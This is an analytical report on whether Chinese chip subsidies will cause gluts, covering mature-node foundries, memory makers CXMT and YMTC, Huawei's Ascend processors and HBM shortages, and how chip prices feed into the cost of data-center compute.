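Logic chips process information. Analysts usually count those made on mature nodes together with power and analog chips from similar factories. *Thin Ice*, a Rhodium Group report (Goujon, Kleinhans and Gormley, 2024), says China made about 31% of the world's mature-node chips at the end of 2023, up from 17% in 2015. The research firm IDC later estimated 28% for 2025, which suggests that analysts define the category differently. TrendForce and the industry association SEMI both forecast 39% for 2027.

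A price war broke out in late 2023, when orders were weak after the pandemic shortage. Chinese trade press reported that SMIC and two smaller foundries, Hua Hong and Nexchip, were taking customers from the American firm GlobalFoundries, Taiwan's PSMC and Samsung by promising lower prices. The foreign foundries reportedly responded with cuts of 10 to 30%. Foundries negotiate prices privately, so outsiders can't check these figures. If the wafer in the earlier example sold at its full cost of $2,500, a 30% cut would bring the price to $1,750, still above the cash cost of $1,500.

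Paul Triolo, a technology adviser at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, argued in CSIS's *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China* that fears of a glut were misplaced. He gives several reasons:

- Mature chips are many separate markets. A factory that makes power chips cannot relieve a shortage of radio chips or flood the market for them.
- Most of China's new capacity belongs to foundries, which produce only what customers have ordered, often under long contracts.
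- Chinese demand is large. An unpublished industry study that Triolo saw estimates that Chinese factories could meet about 90% of it by 2030 if companies finish every announced plant, compared with 37% in 2020.
- SMIC and Hua Hong earned margins close to the industry average, which gives no sign that subsidies were letting them undercut everyone else.

A foundry that makes chips only to order can still have overcapacity, because it has to build its factory years before it gets the orders. If the orders don't come, the surplus appears as idle machines and cheaper wafers instead of unsold chips. The 90% estimate is also an average, so it can be right even if there is a glut of some types of chip. If Chinese plants could meet 120% of demand for display chips and 60% of demand for car chips, and the two markets were the same size, the average would be 90%, but capacity for display chips would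 still exceed demand.

Even if Chinese demand keeps Chinese plants busy, a glut can appear in Taiwan or Germany. If Chinese factories went from meeting 37% of that demand to 90%, the share met by imports could shrink from 63% to 10%, and foreign factories that used to supply China would need new customers.

Goujon and colleagues were more worried than Triolo but did not find a glut either. They took 80% utilization as ideal and found the Chinese foundries moving toward the global average, so they called the data inconclusive. They were concerned about the pace of construction. Companies planned to add capacity for about 4 million wafers a month in China, compared with 3.3 million in the rest of the world. From 2015 to 2022, Chinese foundries also invested far more relative to their sales than foreign competitors did.

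They expected the damage to vary by product. A microcontroller, the small computer inside a car door or a thermostat, runs the buyer's own software, so switching suppliers means redesigning part of the product. Buyers can replace power and analog chips more easily, which makes those chips more vulnerable to a price war.

### What happened after 2024

In early 2025 an IDC analyst told Nikkei Asia that several types of mature chip were already in oversupply. Local governments were backing little-known chipmakers in which companies such as Gree, an appliance maker, and Guangzhou Automobile had bought stakes. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, expected more competition from these chipmakers in the second half of the year and said prices would not rise.

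But SMIC reported running its factories at 95.8% of capacity in the third quarter of 2025, up from about 75% in 2023. By June 2026 Chinese makers of power chips were raising prices because of growing demand from AI servers and electric vehicles, according to DIGITIMES's *China power semiconductor makers raise prices as AI and vehicle demand grows* (2026). Power chips were among the products that Goujon and colleagues had considered most exposed.

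This shows that the price war of 2023 and 2024 was not the start of a collapse like the one in solar panels. Construction in China continued, and demand for at least some mature chips caught up, though others could still be in surplus.

### Memory's earlier gluts

Memory has a longer history of subsidized newcomers than any other kind of chip. American companies dominated DRAM in the 1970s. Japan's government then organized and partly funded a joint research program among its electronics companies. These companies also had banks willing to lend to them through bad years, and by the mid-1980s they made most of the world's DRAM. When demand slumped in 1985, they kept producing and prices collapsed. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM chip, stopped making DRAM.

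American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of selling below cost. In a 1986 agreement with the United States, Japan promised to prevent this, and the US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company from its costs. Japan's trade ministry also pressed Japanese firms to produce less. Demand recovered soon afterward, and DRAM prices rose steeply in 1987 and 1988. American computer makers paid more, and much of the extra money went to the Japanese companies that the agreement was supposed to restrain.

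It also helped Korea. Samsung began making DRAM in 1983, using a design licensed from Micron and credit that the Korean government steered to large industrial groups. It lost money on DRAM for several years, until high prices in 1988 made the business profitable. By 1992 it was the world's largest DRAM maker.

Later gluts drove out most of the other sellers. Hyundai took over LG's memory business in 1999, and the combined company, Hynix, survived the next slump only because its creditors, some of them state-controlled banks, forgave or converted much of its debt. The United States imposed a 44% duty in 2003 to offset this support. Germany's Qimonda failed in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. Micron bought Elpida the following year, which left Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron with more than 90% of the market.

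Computer makers got very cheap memory in each glut and then bought from fewer suppliers, much as television makers later did with display panels.

### CXMT and YMTC

China's two main memory makers are the latest subsidized entrants. CXMT, which makes DRAM, started in Hefei, the city that also financed BOE's display plants. YMTC makes NAND in Wuhan.

Estimates of CXMT's size vary. The research firm Yole put its share of world DRAM capacity at 11.1% and expected 13.9% by 2027, according to Nikkei Asia's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*. Citrini Research is much more bullish, as Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* reports:

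| DRAM maker | Wafers per month, end of 2026 (Citrini estimate) |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 720,000 |
| SK Hynix | 590,000 |
| Micron | 375,000 |
| CXMT | 350,000 |

On these figures, CXMT has 17% of the four companies' capacity, more than Yole expected even for 2027. Counting wafers overstates CXMT's share of memory capacity, because its older processes fit fewer bits on each wafer.

Citrini forecasts that CXMT will process 950,000 wafers a month in 2030, 800,000 of them on 1a and 1b, two generations of DRAM manufacturing that its rivals introduced in 2021 and 2023. An older process matters less during a shortage, when customers will take any memory that works, but it will raise CXMT's cost per bit relative to its rivals' when prices fall.

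CXMT is building plants in Shanghai with two to three times the capacity of its Hefei base and plans to start production there in 2027. YMTC also plans to open its third Wuhan plant in 2027 and to use half of it for DRAM. Both companies want to make high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese AI processors badly need, but American restrictions on equipment could delay these plans. Citrini assumes that Chinese lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, will remove the bottleneck by 2028. Tom's Hardware doubts they will produce much memory before the early 2030s.

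YMTC is closer to its competitors in market share. It shipped 14% of the world's NAND in the second quarter of 2026, behind Samsung with 25% and SK Hynix with 22%, according to Kwon's *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (2026). It reached that share even though the US put it on a trade blacklist in 2022 and it lost a likely contract with Apple as a result. Suppliers told Nikkei Asia that YMTC has since found ways to make its chips with less advanced machines.

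### How CXMT earned an 85% margin

CXMT lost 2.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it made a profit of 77.6 billion yuan ($11.6 billion), according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit*. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 14% to 85%.

A price rise alone can lift a margin from 14% to 85%. Suppose a chip cost $86 to make in 2025 and sold for $100, a 14% margin. If the cost stays the same, the margin reaches 85% when the price reaches $573.

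Prices did rise on that scale. AI data centers were buying more memory than the industry could make, and manufacturers had moved part of their DRAM capacity to high-bandwidth memory. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 18 to 23% that quarter, and probably more. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast a further rise of 90 to 95% the next quarter. Together, those increases would multiply the price by about 2.3. Increases before and after those two quarters probably account for most of the rest. CXMT's plants were full, so its cost per chip may also have fallen. If it fell by 30%, a price of about $400 would have been enough.

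Subsidies contributed little to this margin directly. When buyers compete for every chip, a subsidized company charges the same price as everyone else and keeps the subsidy's benefit as profit. The subsidies mattered earlier, because they kept CXMT in business through its loss-making years and gave it factories to run when the shortage came. Without those factories, memory would have been even scarcer. But the subsidies did not make DRAM cheap for CXMT's customers, and the profit went to its shareholders, many of them state investors.

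CXMT can also use its profits to build new plants. Its six-month profit was more than half of the 138.7 billion yuan that the Big Fund raised in 2014 for the entire chip industry. It was also more than twice the 29.5 billion yuan that CXMT had planned to raise by listing its shares, which began trading in Shanghai in July. The next Chinese memory plants may therefore need much less state money, and a future glut could come as much from reinvested profits as from subsidies.

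### Prices in 2027 and 2028

By late November 2026, TrendForce expected NAND and DRAM prices to part ways. The table combines its forecasts for changes from one quarter to the next, as reported by Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026), EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) and GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026):

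| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | +10 to 15% | +8 to 13% |
| Q1 2027 | +5 to 10% | 0 to −5% |
| Q2 2027 | +3 to 8% | Falling for all products |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 | 0 to +5% each, possibly flat | Falling, perhaps faster |
| Q1 2028 | First fall | – |

The NAND forecast worsened quickly. In July, TrendForce still expected supply to loosen only in the second half of 2027, according to Yicai's *2027年下半年NAND Flash供给将趋向宽松 价格可能面临修正压力* (2026). Chinese cloud companies then cut their 2027 orders for solid-state drives by more than American companies added, which helped create a NAND surplus. The Chinese companies already had large stocks and could not get enough AI processors to go with new drives.

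Supply is growing too. TrendForce expects the industry to produce 25 to 30% more bits of NAND in 2027. YMTC is contributing to this growth and, according to TrendForce, has become more flexible in price negotiations. But YMTC has only 14% of shipments, so it would have to almost triple its output to supply all of the growth. Most of the increase must come from its competitors, which are also expanding and packing more bits into each chip.

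Even then, NAND will not be cheap by past standards. TrendForce expects NAND revenue to grow 29% in 2027, to $419.3 billion, according to ITHome's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). If the number of bits sold grows as fast as production, the average price per bit in 2027 will be about the same as in 2026. The forecast price declines would mostly undo increases from late 2026.

DRAM buyers will have to wait longer for lower prices. If the increases in the table happen in the first half of 2027 and prices then stay flat, DRAM will end the year 8 to 19% more expensive than it began. TrendForce's base case has prices falling in 2028, and its pessimistic case has them first falling in the last quarter of 2027, according to Yicai's *需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). The broker GF Securities expects a much sharper drop, from a peak of $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028,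 according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. These are presumably contract prices, since a two-gigabyte DDR5 chip already cost about $60, or $30 per gigabyte, on the open market in late November. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that cloud companies are spending 47% of their capital budgets on memory this year, so it matters a great deal to them which forecast is right.

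Samsung expects memory shortages to last through 2028, and SK Hynix says it has effectively sold its DRAM and high-bandwidth memory through 2029. But SK Hynix's total includes quantities it is still negotiating, and its long-term agreements cover only somewhat more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Both companies also benefit if customers believe memory will stay scarce, because worried customers sign contracts sooner and accept higher prices.

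Chinese cloud companies recently cut DRAM orders that were outside their long-term agreements, and American companies quickly bought what they gave up. If the Americans also cut back, no buyers of similar size could replace them, and prices for the uncommitted half would probably fall first. TrendForce already sees buyers reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028, partly because American policy may delay new data centers. Investors had already begun to worry in July about a glut by 2028, as Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*.

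### Testing the explanation from demand

The simplest reading of these three markets is that subsidized factories cause a price collapse only when capacity grows faster than demand. SiC makers built factories for an electric-car boom that came late. Foundries added a lot of capacity for mature chips and cut prices for a time, but demand then caught up. In DRAM, AI created more demand than all the new factories could meet. This reading is close to a truism, so other differences between the markets are worth checking for a better explanation.

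The number of sellers may explain the difference. Dozens of Chinese companies made SiC wafers, while three companies dominate DRAM and can hold back supply, and some evidence suggests they do. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that manufacturers were restricting shipments, and that industry sources expected supply from the leading firms to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. Total production is growing, so this forecast probably refers to the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reports that those agreements were already making the shortage worse for other customers in September.

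However, the same three companies dominated DRAM in 2023, when prices crashed and Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won. CXMT faced the same rivals in early 2025, when its margin was 14%. Concentration can explain why prices rose so far once memory was scarce, but not when they rose. It may matter more in the future. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) suggests that long-term agreements could dampen the industry's booms and busts and keep margins above their past averages.

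Differences in how standardized the products are could also explain why some prices fell more than others. This would help explain why foundries, which make custom chips, cut prices less than SiC wafer makers did. But buyers can switch easily between brands of DRAM, so memory should have had the worst price war, and the opposite happened.

Export controls also differ between the markets. Chinese firms could buy or build most SiC equipment freely, while the memory makers CXMT and YMTC had to work around restrictions. Without the controls, Chinese memory makers would probably have expanded faster and made the memory shortage milder. But this supports the explanation that prices depend on demand and capacity, because the controls affect prices by limiting how much capacity China can add.

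NAND and DRAM offer the best comparison. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make both types of memory, each type has one large subsidized Chinese entrant, and the United States restricts equipment for making both. In late 2026 Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for both. American buyers absorbed the spare DRAM but not all of the spare NAND, and price forecasts for the two diverged within weeks. The comparison is imperfect because NAND has more sellers and some DRAM capacity goes to high-bandwidth memory. But demand changed in those weeks, while the subsidies and the number of sellers did not.

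Forecasts of a shortage are therefore only as reliable as the demand forecasts behind them. Citrini expects the world to need 157.5 exabytes (billion gigabytes) of DRAM in 2030 and to produce 128.8, even after China more than doubles its capacity. Almost half of the expected demand comes from processors that run AI agents. If total demand turned out 18% lower than Citrini expects, the shortage would disappear, and if demand were lower still, the new Chinese plants would be competing for orders.

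## Why AI processors remain scarce in China

A Chinese chip glut could make compute cheap only if it included AI processors, and in 2026 China was short of them. SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that makes 7-nanometre chips in volume, so Chinese designers of AI processors increasingly depend on it. The state has financed SMIC since the Big Fund's 2014 round, but it cannot buy SMIC the most advanced machines. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is even scarcer.

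### Signs of shortage in 2026

By September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for the Ascend 950DT, its newest AI processor with fast memory. This was 20 to 50% more than two months earlier, depending on the contract, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon, a smaller rival, raised the price of its next processor by 20 to 30%. Huawei also admitted that it could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

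SMIC was raising its prices too. It used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter, according to James's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026), and 97.3% in the third, according to the Economic Observer's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026). Foundries normally keep about 5% of their capacity for engineering tests and research. SMIC slowed this work to fill urgent orders, which may delay improvements that would let it make more chips later.

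These utilization figures cover all of SMIC's factories, most of which make older chips. The evidence on advanced chips is more limited, but it also suggests that capacity is short. Fifteen designers were competing for SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity in July, according to Liang and Li's *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (2026). By late November, customers had claimed almost all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, an analyst told the Economic Observer. A commentary on TMTPost, *华为43%，寒武11%*, puts Chinese demand for AI processors in 2026 at 4.2 million and SMIC's maximum output at 2.6 million, but does not explain either figure.

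US policy then added to the demand. Before a US rule of November 16, TSMC and Samsung could make chips at 16 nanometres or below for a Chinese company without a license if they confirmed that each chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Chinese designers now need a license or an official ruling that the controls do not cover their chip, and those who get neither will have to look for capacity at home. The rule also restricts how much compute Chinese companies can use in foreign data centers, where they had planned or installed nearly 100,000 processors. Later that month, shares in Biren, one of the smaller designers, fell 25% in one day.

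### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

A factory prints many copies of a chip on each wafer and cuts them apart into dies. A single defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects land at random, the share of dies with none is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

*A* is the die's area in square centimetres, and *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre. SMIC does not publish its yields. As an illustration, the research group Epoch AI supposes that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work. Those dies measure 137 mm², or 1.37 cm², so *D* would be about 0.26.

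Huawei's main AI processor of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies of about 665 mm² each. The Ascend 950 uses two of about 400 mm². The table applies the same defect density to both, allows for partial dies at the wafer's edge and leaves out losses in packaging:

| Processor | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies | Processors per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 80 | 18% | 14 | 7 |
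| Ascend 950 | 143 | 35% | 51 | 25 |

With the smaller dies, SMIC gets about three and a half times as many processors from a wafer, but each one is weaker, so the gain in compute is smaller. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors (first sold in 2022) with the same theoretical speed. Its totals imply that a 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as 0.5. A wafer of 950s therefore provides about 13 H100-equivalents, compared with 6 for a wafer of 910Cs.

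Huawei could use large dies earlier because it did not depend on SMIC to make them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, in violation of export controls. As that stock ran down, Huawei had to design a processor that SMIC could make economically.

The formula exaggerates the waste, because a designer can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the chip as a slower version. SMIC will also improve with practice. If it cut *D* to 0.10, the yield of a 400 mm² die would rise to 67%, and the same machines would produce 48 Ascend 950s per wafer instead of 25.

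### Advanced chips without advanced lithography

TSMC makes its most advanced chips with lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose wavelength is short enough to print very fine lines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China.

SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints each fine pattern as several coarser ones, one after another. Each exposure takes time and has to line up with the last, so defects are more likely. According to the TMTPost commentary, wafers made this way take two to three times as long as TSMC's and cost 40 to 50% more. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and its packaging partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC's comparable chips take about three.

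Subsidies can cover these extra costs but do not remove them. If SMIC ever had spare capacity, its prices could fall toward its cash cost, but that cost would still be higher than TSMC's for a similar chip.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin processors. A teardown of a Huawei phone chip also found a large gap in energy efficiency (Lee, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, 2026). Epoch AI expects the density gap to last through 2030 because Chinese companies probably won't have advanced lithography machines of their own before then. Citrini forecasts that Chinese machines will remove the bottleneck by 2028, but its forecast is for memory factories.

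The controls are better at keeping SMIC on old processes than at stopping it from adding capacity. Patel and colleagues point out that some SMIC plants can still buy an ASML deep-ultraviolet machine that is good enough for 7-nanometre chips. Japan and the Netherlands often match new American restrictions months later or not at all, which gives Chinese firms time to stockpile equipment. Huawei is also building factories and has created its own equipment maker, SiCarrier.

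Even the chipmaking equipment that Chinese companies are allowed to buy now takes a long time to arrive, because chipmakers everywhere are expanding. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said in November that popular equipment takes 16 to 24 months and the scarcest types take even longer. SMIC's investment fell to $1.09 billion in the third quarter partly because of these delays. Even if the state doubled SMIC's budget now, the company could not get much more equipment before 2028, whereas solar companies could turn a subsidy into a working factory within a few years.

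### The memory bottleneck

The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. Chinese buyers had already acquired about 13 million stacks, enough for roughly 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining stock in 2026. China is only starting to produce its own HBM. The DRAM maker CXMT began 2026 with capacity for about 5,000 HBM wafers a month, and SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of the year.

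Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI processors in 2026, with memory from several sources:

| Processor | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these processors use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei copes with the HBM shortage by selling the 950 in two versions. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes of data per second, and the 950DT's moves 4. Slow memory is less of a problem when a model reads a user's request, because the processor does many calculations with each piece of data. When the model writes an answer, it must fetch its parameters again for every few characters, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

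The smuggling estimate is the weakest part of the table. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in two memory distributors' revenue and calls it highly speculative. Still, prices suggest that buyers are desperate for memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker said that a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, had gone from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find their own memory for its next processor, the 960DT. The Information's report relies heavily on anonymous dealers. But if a unit is one stack, the four stacks in the smaller version of the 950DT would cost about $16,000, more than 40% of the card's September price.

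The 960DT will not ease the shortage. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that it has 288 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the full 950DT. Huawei says it is also twice as fast. A given supply of HBM will therefore be enough for half as many 960DTs as 950DTs, with about the same total compute.

Huawei plans to present a custom high-bandwidth memory (HBM) design at a conference in February 2027, according to Faisal's *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (2026). The design's connection is twice as wide as today's best, but a conference paper does not show that a Chinese factory can make it in volume.

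### Packaging

In June 2026, TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* listed packaging, advanced manufacturing and HBM as severely constrained in China. By November, the Economic Observer reported that packaging was under less pressure. JCET, one of China's largest packaging companies, had raised its planned investment for the year from 11 billion to 18.2 billion yuan, mainly to expand advanced packaging.

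Packaging is the stage that most resembles solar manufacturing. Chinese firms have decades of experience in it, and Epoch AI finds that American controls do not cover most of the machines for bonding one die to another. Subsidies could plausibly create overcapacity in packaging, but that would do little for AI developers, since packaging plants still need dies and memory.

Huawei still depends on packaging to make faster processors. Its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is meant to be four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process will probably fit only 20% more transistors in the same area, so most of the improvement has to come from putting more silicon in each package. The 970 may need about three times as much silicon as the 950, so each packaging failure would waste more.

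Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This is harder than stacking memory because processors run hotter and tolerate fewer defects. If the factory bonds whole wafers, it can't discard the bad dies first, so some good dies are bonded to bad ones and wasted. At a yield of 35% per layer, only 12% of the stacks would be good. Huawei is starting with small phone chips, and Epoch AI expects the first stacked Ascend in 2030.

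### What the Ascend 950 delivers

AI processors work faster when they use less precise numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the Ascend 950DT can perform about a quadrillion operations per second, half as many as Nvidia's H100. With 4-bit numbers, it can perform two quadrillion, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. Its memory is about as fast as the H100's and half as fast as the B300's. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and its successor, the H200, but it may be comparing the 950PR's 4-bit speed with the 8-bit speed of the H100 and H200, which do not support 4-bit numbers.

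The gap is probably wider in practice, because Nvidia's software is more mature and keeps more of the processor busy. Huawei compensates by linking more processors into one system, 384 in the CloudMatrix 384 compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But that system draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia one.

The shortage has also removed much of Huawei's price advantage. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit compute per dollar as the 950DT and equal memory speed per dollar. At the 950DT's September price of $37,255, the B300 offers 6.3 times as much compute per dollar and almost twice the memory speed per dollar. Chinese companies pay Huawei's price because they cannot legally import a B300.

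### Forecasts that seem to conflict

SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow quickly. Around the same time, McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, expected Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia. The wafer figures below are from SemiAnalysis, and the rest are McGuire's:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's advanced wafers per month | 45,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
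| Huawei's AI processors, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's AI processors, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's compute relative to Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Both forecasts can be right. Wafer capacity measures only one stage of production, and SemiAnalysis itself expected an HBM shortage to prevent much of that capacity from being used for AI. McGuire counts finished processors and compares them with a competitor that is growing faster. In his high case, Huawei makes five times as many processors in 2027 as in 2025. Nvidia's output roughly doubles, but its best processor goes from five to seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's.

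Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million processors, halfway between McGuire's two cases. That is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or just under 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei could not make a million Ascend processors in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes 990,000 without any, so the prediction was just about right. SemiAnalysis also expected Chinese HBM to support 250,000 to 300,000 processors, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000. But SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and half of Huawei's processors now use it.

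SMIC's capacity is harder to check. At the yields in the earlier example, 1.5 million Ascends would take fewer than 9,000 wafers a month, even if SMIC made every die. That is less than a fifth of SemiAnalysis's figure for the end of 2025, so it is hard to explain why fifteen designers are waiting in line. Phone chips and other companies' processors use some of the rest. SMIC may also have less capacity than SemiAnalysis estimates. Tom's Hardware reports a plan to expand fivefold in two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies that it starts from 20,000. The Ascends alone would take more than 40% of that.

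Rising prices suggest that a surplus of AI processors is still far off. They are better evidence than Huawei's small output relative to Nvidia's, because Huawei would still have unsold processors if it made 2% as much compute as Nvidia and Chinese customers wanted only 1%.

### Where the Big Fund is spending

According to Patel and colleagues, the Big Fund's 2024 round put $2 billion into CXMT, whose high-bandwidth memory Huawei needs. The round's shift toward AI chips, packaging and equipment is a sensible response to the bottlenecks, and is less likely to cause a quick glut than funding more factories that use familiar technology.

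SMIC does not seem to be short of cash. Its third-quarter revenue reached a record $3.19 billion and its profit more than doubled, according to Ma's *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). State money probably matters more to equipment makers, which may lose money for years before their machines work well enough to sell. The state could also pay SMIC to make 5-nanometre chips at a loss on old machines. That would increase China's supply of advanced processors, but they would be expensive to make.

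### When a surplus could appear

The plans and forecasts for the rest of the decade give a rough timetable:

| Date | Expected development |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Huawei launches the Ascend 960DT |
| Second half of 2027 | More advanced manufacturing capacity opens in China |
| Mid to late 2028 | Memory supply catches up with demand, according to SMIC |
| End of 2028 | CXMT can process 100,000 HBM wafers a month |
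| 2030 | SMIC reaches its target of 500,000 advanced wafers a month; Huawei launches a stacked Ascend |
| After 2030 | Chinese firms may have their own advanced lithography machines |

A surplus before 2028 is unlikely unless demand drops. Zhao sees no early end to the shortage (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*), though he benefits if customers believe him. Alibaba's chief executive, whose company has to buy compute, expects compute in China to be scarcest in 2027 and 2028.

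More Chinese HBM will not quickly change this. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM would support only about a million H100-equivalents of Huawei processors in 2028. That is barely more than Huawei is making in 2026, counting processors that use stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory. Even if Huawei also got ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM, its 2028 output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

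The shortage could ease by 2030. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year if China's memory makers expand even faster than most analysts expect. Output would have to roughly double every year from 2026. Whether this creates a glut depends on demand. According to McGuire, the compute used for the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. If Chinese demand more than doubles each year, the shortage will continue. If demand growth slows after SMIC and CXMT have installed their new machines, both companies will have good reason to keep the machines running, and fifteen chip designers could end up in a price war.

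The surplus might first appear as dies without enough HBM to go with them. If SMIC reached 100,000 advanced wafers a month and used a quarter of them for the Ascend 950, it could make enough dies for about 7.5 million processors a year at the yields in the earlier example. Once ordinary DRAM is plentiful again, Huawei could pair the extra dies with slower memory, as it does in the 950PR. These chips would process long documents cheaply but would be much less useful for training.

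Imports could end the shortage sooner than subsidies. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 in China. McGuire calculates that three million H200s would provide more compute than Chinese companies could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. But Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad, while Washington requires them to use these H200s only in China. Nvidia had not shipped any of them when Tom's Hardware reported on the standoff.

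If China did have too many processors, foreign developers might rent them without importing any. In November, Huawei and its partners opened a data center in southern China for foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). It cost 1 billion yuan. Even if all of that had gone to processors, it would have bought at most 4,000 Ascend 950DTs at September's price.

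## How far cheaper chips would lower the price of compute

The price of an hour of compute covers much more than the use of a processor, so even a severe glut in one kind of chip can make little difference to it.

### What an hour costs to provide

In simplified form, a data center's owner has to recover:

cost per processor-hour = (equipment × f₁ + buildings × f₂ + electricity + other running costs) ÷ (processors × hours used)

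The factors f₁ and f₂ convert a one-time purchase price into a yearly cost that includes the return investors expect. Each equals r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where *r* is the yearly return and *n* is the number of years the purchase lasts. At a 10% return, a server that lasts six years costs about 23% of its price per year.

Epoch AI applied this method to a typical American data center with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, all Nvidia GB200 systems. Using factors of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, it calculated a cost of $8.5 billion a year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the facility needs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, and servers make up 60% of the total cost. The other rows in the table are calculated from the model's totals and its electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The split between networking and buildings is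 rough.

| Item | Cost per year (USD billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including processors and memory | 5.1 | 60% |
| Buildings, cooling and substations | about 1.65 | 19% |
| Networking | about 0.85 | 10% |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 7% |
| Other running costs | 0.3 | 4% |

Fifty megawatts can power about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At that rate, 1 gigawatt can power about 480,000, and an hour on one costs about $2 if they are all in use around the clock. If half the hours go unused, the cost nearly doubles.

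The result also depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year ($3.09 an hour) if servers last three years and falls to $7 billion ($1.66 an hour) if they last seven. By comparison, free electricity would save 14 cents an hour.

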